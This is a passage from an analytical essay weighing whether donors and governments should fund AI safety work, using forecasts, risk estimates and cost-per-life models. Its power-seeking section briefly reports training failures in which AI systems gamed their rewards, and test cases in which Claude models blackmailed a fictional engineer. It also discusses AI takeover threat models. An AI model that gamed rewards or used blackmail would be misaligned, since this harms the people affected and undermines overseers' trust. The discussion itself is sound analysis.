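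Outside causes also seem important for empires. Ciliberti suggests that large empires usually fall to rare shocks such as invasions or climate crises, and that surviving longer doesn't make an empire safer because its rivals keep adapting too. AI would give those rivals new capabilities as well. It might also make upheaval more frequent. If a decade with advanced AI brought as much upheaval as a century without it, an empire that would last about 300 years at the historical rate of collapse would last about 30.

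The longer the effects need to last, the more of an empire's yearly risk of ending AI would have to remove. Removing 99% of it would raise an empire's average life to about 30,000 years, which is longer than the 17,000 years for which a grant with p = 10⁻¹⁰ must make a difference in Tarsney's Earth-only model. But the chance of lasting a million years would be only about one in 400 trillion. For an even chance of lasting that long, AI would have to remove 99.98% of the risk.

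A world government with no rivals could plausibly come close to that figure, because no other state could conquer it. No state has ever ruled the whole world, so the historical record neither supports nor refutes this. The record does give reason to doubt that anyone will achieve such dominance, or that the first attempts to make it permanent will work. For example, the leaders of the Third Reich spoke of it lasting a thousand years, but it is among the shortest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data.

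Suppose someone gives a 10% credence to a complete break with the historical pattern, in which a dominant institution has a one in 10 million chance of ending each year, and otherwise expects it to end at the historical rate for empires. The institution then has about a 13% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and roughly a quarter of that comes from the historical pattern. Its chance of lasting a million years is about 9%, practically all from the possibility of a break. If the credence in a break were one in a million, the million-year chance would be slightly less than one in a million. The lifespans of past institutions can't show which credence is right, so the case for million-year effects on values and institutions depends on the arguments about AI itself.

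## How well people predict long-run effects

Historical records show how long some effects have lasted, but not whether anyone could have predicted them. There are few long-range forecasts that anyone can check. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that old forecasts are often too vague to score. Others are hard to check because nobody has reliable data on the outcomes they predicted.

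### Forecasts checked after 25 years

The best exception comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for measuring the accuracy of political experts. He collected forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

Forecasters judged how likely each of 21 countries, such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In another set of questions, used only in 1997, they judged whether secession, war or negotiation would change particular borders, such as those of Sudan or between Russia and Ukraine. Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

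The table shows their Brier scores. A Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The benchmark is an imaginary forecaster who knew how often such events would happen but not where.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
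|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, benchmark | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, benchmark | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation forecast well even 25 years ahead, giving on average a 72% chance to the developments that happened and 9% to those that didn't. On questions about borders, expertise made no difference. The forecasters' error on those questions was a third below the benchmark at five years, but only about an eighth below it at 25.

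This is evidence of foresight, but there isn't much of it. Only 15 of the forecasters counted as proliferation experts, and all the successes in that subject concern India, Pakistan and North Korea. Extending the trends, Tetlock and colleagues project that proliferation experts would still do better after a century than someone who always answers 50%, while border forecasters would do no better than that after just over 50 years. But always answering 50% is a poor strategy for rare events. It scores 0.25, which is worse than the border benchmark's 0.17 at 25 years.

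The study provides almost no evidence about small probabilities. Forecasters had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and 65% of their answers were zero. Someone who thought the chance was 3% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a billion.

Forecasts of a catastrophe are hard to score. In 1997, proliferation experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, compared with 18% for the other forecasters. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had used one in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without nuclear use, so we can't tell from this outcome whether the experts were right or lucky.

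### How uncertainty grows with time

Predicting the effect of an action is also harder than predicting an event, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the action. Randomised trials provide that comparison. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, by David Bernard, uses eight trials from development economics that followed people for 5 to 20 years after they received cash, deworming pills, psychotherapy or other help.

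The forecasts came from a statistical model fitted to data on a separate set of people to estimate how short-term results, such as a child's health, relate to later ones, such as income. The model then predicted the later results for both groups in the trial, and the difference between the groups was the predicted effect. Because the trials measured people several times, Bernard could predict the same effect over different lengths of time. For example, the ten-year effect of deworming on income can be predicted from the first two years of data or the first six.

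Bernard measured effects in standard deviations and noise as the average squared error, after correcting for a tendency to underestimate the benefits. The noise grew by only 0.0009 a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no growth.

Bernard then asked how much a careful person should trust an estimate as its noise grows. The answer uses Bayesian updating, which combines new evidence with a prior, the view one held before seeing the evidence. Bernard's prior is that an action's effect is zero on average, with a variance of 0.054, the variance of the true effects in the trials. The weight on an estimate of the effect t years from now is then

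weight = 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.0009 × t).

Suppose an analyst estimates that a project will produce 100 units of benefit every year forever. For the 60th year, the variance of the noise equals the variance of the prior, so the estimate gets a weight of one half and we should expect 50 units. We should expect 10 units in the 540th year and only 1 in the 5,940th. (Bernard's unrounded figures are 561 and 6,168 years.) Over a million years, the total expected benefit equals about 580 years at the full rate.

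Under this formula, the long run still counts but can't dominate. If we treat the yearly benefits in Tarsney's Earth-only model as raw estimates and shrink them the same way, a grant that had to make a difference for 170 years to break even would instead need about 960 years. A grant that needed 17,000 years would never break even, because all 500 million years of the Earth's future would count as only about 960 years. This combination is too harsh, since Tarsney's model already discounts for some of the same doubts, and Bernard warns against counting a prior twice in this way.

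The bigger problem is extrapolation. The longest trial lasted 20 years, and the weight at that horizon is still 75%, so all the large shrinkage happens at horizons longer than any trial. A million years is 50,000 times longer than that. The table shows how much the results depend on the assumed growth of the noise.

| How the noise grows | Years until the weight is 10% | Years until it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
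| Steadily, at Bernard's preferred rate | 561 | 6,168 |
| Steadily, at the top of the confidence interval | 158 | 1,735 |
| Faster and faster | 68 | 337 |
| More and more slowly | 13,276 | 484,318 |

The prior matters as much as the noise. If we think actions might have larger effects in the far future than in the near future, the variance of the prior should grow with the time horizon, and if it grows as fast as the noise, the weight on the forecast stops falling. One commenter argued that the variance should shrink instead, because an action is likely to matter less in ten million years than in ten. This is the same disagreement about persistence, and deworming trials can't settle it. Bernard also notes that a bell-shaped prior centred on zero may be a poor fit for AI, since many people expect AI to go either very well or very badly.

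### Estimates of the risk from AI

For AI, the largest set of careful forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions about politics and economics. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and won prizes for good explanations. The table gives the median estimates as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. "Catastrophe" means AI causes more than 10% of people to die within five years, and "extinction" means it leaves fewer than 5,000 alive.

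| Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but neither is tiny. In the $1 million grant example, replacing the 10% baseline risk with the superforecasters' 0.38% would divide the grant's value by about 26, while estimates of how much of the risk a grant removes differ by factors of thousands or millions. Even the superforecasters gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the main risks to humanity.

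These figures leave out some outcomes that longtermists worry about. A permanent AI takeover that left nearly everyone alive would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction. MacAskill thinks humanity would probably survive an AI takeover, so on his view the tournament's questions leave out most of the danger.

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would answer. Those who did this best gave lower estimates, with a median of 0.24% for extinction among the top fifth of AI experts. But superforecasters often discuss forecasts within their small community, so their high scores may reflect familiarity with each other's opinions more than knowledge of AI.

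Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. A later project brought AI sceptics and people concerned about AI together to find the source of their disagreement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, they differed by roughly 20 percentage points on the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they could find would, in expectation, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

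However, the same groups gave similar estimates, 30% and 40%, of the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute may therefore be about when these harms would happen. The timing matters to a donor because safety research done today is less likely to help with a danger that arrives in 500 years.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

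When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the results, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
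| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' record on these questions doesn't show that they are right about extinction. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more than the superforecasters, and the groups were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that current trends would continue. The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk.

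Superforecasters do think faster AI progress would raise the risk. After the tournament, the organisers asked what the risk would be if AI that could fully and cheaply replace human labour arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ slightly from those above because only some participants answered.) Even when both groups assumed the same technology, the experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters', so most of the disagreement must be about what such systems would do.

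Forecasters may be getting better at predicting AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both greatly underestimated progress at first. The researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that in a later survey about 2025, the median forecast was close on four of five tests but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. One likely reason is that people hadn't extended the existing trend.

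The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the first results, reported in *Introducing LEAP*, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast they would come. The institute had to correct its account of one question, which had asked panellists to predict other people's later judgement, not simply what would happen. In June 2026, the panel returned to its 2025 question about AI's impact by 2040 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Another round, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people, as well as smaller harms such as losses from cybercrime. Panellists answered many of its questions under particular scenarios of AI progress, which should help separate disagreements about how fast AI will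 improve from disagreements about how dangerous it will be.

### Whether AI systems would seek that much power

If the groups disagree mainly about what advanced AI would do, arguments about its behaviour matter more than forecasts of test scores. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the common claim that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.

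Thorstad separates three versions of this claim. The weakest is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. A stronger version is that many agents would therefore pursue power. The argument for existential risk depends on the strongest version, that they would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the law.

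Those who expect AI systems to lack such scruples often point to training failures. One system, rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures will continue to some degree, but notes that many involve very simple systems and that none comes close to the indifference a takeover would require. Language models understand what people mean much better than these simple systems do. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Some theorems also show that, in a certain sense, most goals are better served by keeping one's options open, but Thorstad argues that these don't establish the strongest version either.

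Carlsmith's calculation, which Thorstad criticises, multiplies four probabilities: a 65% chance that powerful AI agents will be feasible by 2070, an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them, a 40% chance that safe ones will be much harder to build than tempting but unsafe ones, and a 65% chance that some unsafe ones will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage. The product is about 14%, and Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe was 5%. Thorstad's criticism applies to the last two probabilities. If a reader found it persuasive enough to lower both to 10% and left everything else unchanged, the 5% would fall to about 0.2%. This is a large reduction, but people would pay to avoid a one-in-500 risk in other parts of life.

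There are also good replies to Thorstad. A conclusion can have a 5% chance of being true even if the argument for it fails to establish it, and a donor only needs the probability. A system that can give the right answer may not act on it. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude models that could discuss ethics fluently blackmailed a fictional engineer. And a catastrophe might require only one or a few power-seeking systems, while the strongest version of Thorstad's argument concerns a wide range of them. Thorstad could respond that a lone system would have to overcome all the others, and that blackmail in a test is far from taking over the world. His criticism is a good reason to prefer estimates below Carlsmith's, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as negligible.

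### Predicting survival without predicting what follows

A doctor who cures a child of malaria doesn't need to know what the child will be doing in 50 years. Similarly, if a project lowers the risk of extinction over the next five years, the size of any error in estimating that reduction doesn't depend on whether we count the consequences over a century or a million years.

The later future still brings uncertainty, but this needn't grow in the way Bernard's noise does. Suppose someone thinks that a surviving civilisation has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad. Survival is then worth a fifth as much as it would be if a good future were certain, and this fraction is the same for year 100 as for year 6,000. Bernard's formula would reduce the estimate for year 6,000 to about 1% of its original size. (Later disasters would lower the value of survival further, as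 in Tarsney's model.)

Survival over a few years may be predictable, but a project's effect on it is much harder to verify. Superforecasters put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, and AI experts put it at 0.02%. Survival to 2030 is only 1.0002 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts', so it would barely help show which estimate was better. No record of survival could confirm that a grant had lowered the risk by one in ten million. Donors have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a safety method works on current models and whether developers adopt it.

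The advantage is also smaller for dangers that leave people or AI systems in charge of a large future, because a donor then has to judge which of two populated futures would be better. That judgment is hardest for a donor who wants to influence which government or constitution AI makes permanent, because the donor has to predict how particular values would work out over centuries. Tetlock's forecasters did little better than the benchmark at predicting borders 25 years ahead.

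## Estimates that count only people alive now

A donor who counts only the deaths of people alive today doesn't have to predict the distant future. Whether a good outcome lasts doesn't affect this donor's estimate, so the break-even durations in Tarsney's models don't apply. The stakes are still large, because an AI catastrophe could kill about 8 billion people.

### The cost of averting one death

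Suppose $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the chance that everyone dies by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that averts 800,000 expected deaths, at $1,250 each. If the effect is 100 times smaller, the same money averts 8,000 expected deaths, at $125,000 each.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, puts the cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for vaccination incentives and $5,500 for bednets. AI safety work is about three or four times as cost-effective as these programmes if the larger effect is right, and at least 20 times less cost-effective if the smaller one is. At $4,500 per life, the two kinds of work are equally cost-effective if $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the chance of everyone dying by about one in 36,000.

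The larger effect is the same as Todd's estimate for extinction risk from all sources. The table also includes Greaves and MacAskill's assumption for AI and Tarsney's low estimate from working hours.

| Source of the effect size | Fall in the chance of extinction per $1 billion | Cost per expected death averted |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 1 in 10,000 | $1,250 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 100,000 | $12,500 |
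| The example with a smaller effect | 1 in 1 million | $125,000 |
| Tarsney's low estimate | 1 in 50 billion | $6.25 billion |

These estimates count at most 8 billion lives, so a vast future can't make up for a minuscule effect. A longtermist might still fund a project as weak as the one in the last row because of humanity's potential future in space, but a donor who counts only present people would not. That donor still has to accept a very small chance of success, since even on Todd's estimate a $1 million grant has only a one in 10 million chance of preventing the catastrophe.

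Some details make AI safety work look worse. MacAskill gave humanity perhaps an 80% chance of surviving an AI takeover. If $1 billion lowers the chance of a takeover by one in 10,000, and only a fifth of takeovers would kill everyone, the cost rises from $1,250 to $6,250 per death averted, which is more than any of GiveWell's four programmes. This ignores how bad the survivors' lives might be. GiveWell's programmes also mostly save young children, who may have 60 years left to live, while the average person alive today has about 40. And a catastrophe in the 2090s would kill relatively few of the people alive now.

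### How weak the evidence is

GiveWell can draw on many high-quality controlled trials of malaria medicine, but nobody can run such a trial on human extinction. In a forum discussion called *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?*, one commenter said there wasn't, and knew of only one attempt to model the cost-effectiveness of AI safety organisations, by Nuño Sempere in 2021.

A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* doubted that AI safety had easy gains left to find, because the field still lacked agreed methods. The commenter also thought it unclear whether past efforts, other than recruiting and training researchers, had done more good than harm. Another commenter pointed to earlier analyses in which AI safety generally saved present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities do. Those analyses assumed logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of total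 spending removes the same amount of risk. On that assumption, an extra dollar achieves a tenth as much once the field has ten times as much money, so an estimate of $1,250 per life becomes $12,500.

So there is little evidence for either the $1,250 figure or the $125,000 figure. The plausible range includes GiveWell's costs and extends below zero.

### Whether ordinary concern is enough

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argues that people don't need longtermism to make AI risk a priority. In Nanda's view, it is enough to believe that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within our lifetimes and that engineered or natural diseases have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda's own estimate for AI is 10% to 20%. Nanda is sceptical of total utilitarianism and gives people alive today more weight than distant generations, but expects these views to make no important difference to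 what an AI safety researcher should do.

A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, more than the roughly 60 million people who die in a year from all causes. Nanda adds that we don't have to maximise expected value to care about such a risk. We already insist that bridges and planes fail far less often than one time in a thousand, and we don't consider the effort wasted when they don't fail.

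In the comments, Ben Millwood replied that a donor needs a good plan for reducing the 1% risk, not just an important problem. Nanda conceded the point. The bridge comparison also leaves this out, since engineers know how to make bridges safer and can check whether they have succeeded.

The effect need not be large, however. To match GiveWell's charities at $4,500 per life, $1 billion would have to remove only about 1/360 of a 1% risk, or 1/3,600 of a 10% risk. A high estimate of the risk helps Nanda's case only if money removes a similar share of a large risk as of a small one. That may not be true if the risk is high because alignment is very hard.

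Millwood also pointed out that someone working on factory farming is already addressing an important and neglected problem. Nanda accepts that a reasonable person could agree about the size of the AI risk and still put animals or global poverty first. Ordinary concern for living people is enough reason to take AI risk seriously, but it doesn't establish that AI risk should come first.

### How much a country should spend

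Governments usually pay far more than $4,500 to prevent a death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per person, about $85,000 a year. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those it threatened.

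In Jones's model, a society chooses how much to spend on safety during a period of T years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or never threatens them again. If the society spends x, the chance of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how effective the money is. The society should keep raising its spending until the last dollar would do equally good service as consumption. This gives the condition

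s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where s is the share of GDP that goes to safety, η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With η at 0.01, a risk of 1% and V at 180, the answer is about 1.8% of GDP.

For the full calculation, Jones assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years, and that money can remove half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones also gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows what happens when one input changes.

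| Change from the baseline | Recommended share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra present generation | 29.5% |

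Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year in the United States, in about 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was very low or the money achieved too little. A baseline risk of 0.1% would be low enough to make the recommended spending zero. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

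These percentages look too high given Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the baseline, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model compares the value of a whole remaining life with one year of lost consumption, although the spending continues for ten. If all ten years were counted, the baseline inputs would justify no spending, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

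Jones's simpler argument from the value of life doesn't have this problem. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. Jones's baseline, however, is far more pessimistic than most donors are about how effectively spending reduces risk. It implies that the first 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction would cost about $900 billion, compared with $1 billion on Todd's estimate. If the true cost is anywhere near Todd's figure, a large programme is easy to justify. Jones chose the baseline as an illustration, and no data show which figure is closer to the truth.

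### A cost-benefit test for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular set of measures is worth its price to the United States, rather than what the ideal budget would be. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the next century are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together they imply a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On these estimates, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

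The measures include vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, a network that looks for new pathogens in waste water, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit as follows:

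- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million people, this saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives ten years from now and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

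The benefit exceeds the cost even when only people in the United States are counted. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5-point reduction more realistic, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs. If the calculation also uses a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the ratio exceeds 20.

The 0.1-point reduction is the weakest part of the argument. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match our evidence about this one. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. They also don't say how much of the reduction comes from AI work, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. On their cautious assumptions,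 the AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

### Why a donor needs a different benchmark

A policy can pass this test and still be a poor use of a charitable donation. If Shulman and Thornley's measures cost $400 billion and reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they cost about $80,000 per expected death averted worldwide. If they reduce it by 0.5 points, they cost $16,000 per expected death averted, still about three times as much as GiveWell's most expensive programme. AI work that only just passed the government's test would cost about $130,000 per death averted.

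A comment quoted in *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* explains that the $10 million value of a life and GiveWell's cost of about $5,000 to save one have different uses. A government can use the larger figure to decide how much of its citizens' income to spend on their safety. A donor with a fixed budget should instead support whatever saves lives most cheaply, however much a life is worth.

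In many cases, governments should therefore pay for AI safety even though donors who count only present people should not. For example, if $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it averts 330 expected American deaths at about $3 million each. That is worthwhile for the American government, but not for a donor who could fund vitamin A supplements instead. Funding a campaign to persuade the government to act might still be an excellent use of a donation, because a small sum could lead to much larger government spending, but its value would depend on the campaign's chance of success.

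### Longtermism's limited role

Shulman and Thornley conclude that longtermists should ask governments to follow ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would have to impose great sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it from office.

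Shulman and Thornley also argue that adopting only the measures that pass the ordinary test would sacrifice little safety, because the best measures pass it and later ones achieve less. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people and a 10% chance of then causing an existential catastrophe, so the risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve one of these chances, and early detection would halve the other. Either measure alone would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the second would reduce it by only another 0.25. These numbers are invented, and they offer no measurements of how quickly returns diminish for AI safety measures.

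Longtermism would still be a reason to pay for measures that do little for people alive now, especially refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such measures.

If this is right, a government can fund the best safety work without first settling whether AI outcomes are permanent. That question matters more to donors once governments have funded everything that passes the test, because the remaining projects would cost too much to justify by present lives alone.

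### When slower AI could cost lives

People alive today also stand to gain from advanced AI, so work that delays it may harm them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI that served human interests might cure most of what kills them.

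In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years of life, the limit is 33%. The choice in this model is between launching now and never launching, so the 97% is no reason to accept such a risk when waiting could lower it.

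Bostrom therefore also calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. The table gives some of the best delays for people who value all their future years equally.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
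| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety research progresses slowly, and only a short wait is needed if it progresses quickly. In other versions of the model, giving less weight to later years often lengthens the best delay, while a better quality of life after superintelligence shortens it. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the systems exist, then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before deploying them fully, since researchers would learn most from studying the actual systems.

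Bostrom's model makes delay look too harmful because it assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. He uses that constant rate to get an average of 40 remaining years. The actual rate, 170,000 deaths a day, is less than one person in 100 a year, because most people are still far from old age. When the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a one-year delay in the model must lower that risk by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. At today's death rate, about 0.55 points would be enough, and the eight-month delay in the table would become several years.

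Even so, the possible harm from delay is large compared with the benefits in the cost-per-life calculation. Suppose superintelligence would eventually prevent nearly all deaths and is likely to go well. A $1 billion project that averts 800,000 expected deaths would then do more harm than good to people alive today if it also delayed superintelligence by more than about five days. For a project that averts 8,000, the limit would be about an hour. If superintelligence brought much smaller medical gains, or brought them slowly whenever it arrived, a delay would do less harm.

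The objection applies mainly to pauses and restrictions. Safety research that makes an AI system less dangerous without delaying it helps people alive now, because more of them survive to enjoy the benefits. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, it could push development into secret military programmes, or let computing power build up and make a later advance more sudden. Those dangers would matter to longtermists too.

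In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. For Haggstrom, who is 58, the greater worry is dying in an AI catastrophe before 65. Bostrom says in a discussion of the paper that he would not, all things considered, endorse a view that counts only existing people. If future generations also count, the case for waiting is much stronger, because a few years' delay is a small loss compared with losing everyone who might live later.

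## What theories that reject fanaticism say about lasting effects

Donors who reject fanaticism need some way to decide when a probability is too small to act on. The simplest way is to ignore every outcome whose probability falls below a fixed threshold. Their assessment of AI risk work then depends on whether they apply the threshold to the chance of a catastrophe, the chance of preventing it, or the chance that the benefits last.

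### What a threshold removes

Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe that would kall all 8 billion people alive. If it succeeds, there is a 1 in 100 chance that humanity lasts another million years and 80 trillion people benefit. The programme therefore has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of both preventing the catastrophe and securing those million years. It saves about 81 million lives in expectation, and 99% of them come from the million-year case.

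A donor who ignores outcomes less likely than 1 in 100,000 drops the million-year case but keeps the 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. The programme's expected value is then about 800,000 lives, all of them people alive now. That is a hundredth of the earlier estimate, but still a good return on $1 billion.

A $1 million grant pays for a thousandth of the programme. If the effect is proportional to the money, the grant has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 1 in 1 billion chance of preventing it with effects that last a million years. Both chances are below the threshold, so under the same rule the grant is worth nothing, although a thousand such grants make up a programme worth 800,000 lives.

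Nobody has found a principled way to set the threshold. Kosonen (2023) mentions several proposals in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet, a mathematician of the same period, chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. The philosopher Bradley Monton ignores anything less likely than about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is close to the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row. The programme only just counts at Buffon's threshold, while even the $1 million grant and its million-year effects count at Monton's.

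Most estimates put the risk of an AI catastrophe well above all these thresholds. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), Chappell argues that humanity will develop superintelligent AI sooner or later, and that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance that this happens within five years. Chappell adds that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long, and concludes that the risk is too high to neglect and warrants urgent research and precautions.

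This argument addresses only the baseline risk, which is one of the four factors in the value of a grant. It does that well because it works even with low probabilities. If superintelligence had just a 1% chance of arriving within five years and a 10% chance of then causing a catastrophe, the risk would still be 1 in 1,000. But the argument gives no reason to think that a particular grant would lower the risk, or that the benefits would last. One commenter objected that AI safety work is neither tractable nor neglected. Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment. He had aimed the argument at people who say that AI safety isn't worth discussing at all.

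### How long the future must be without unlikely scenarios

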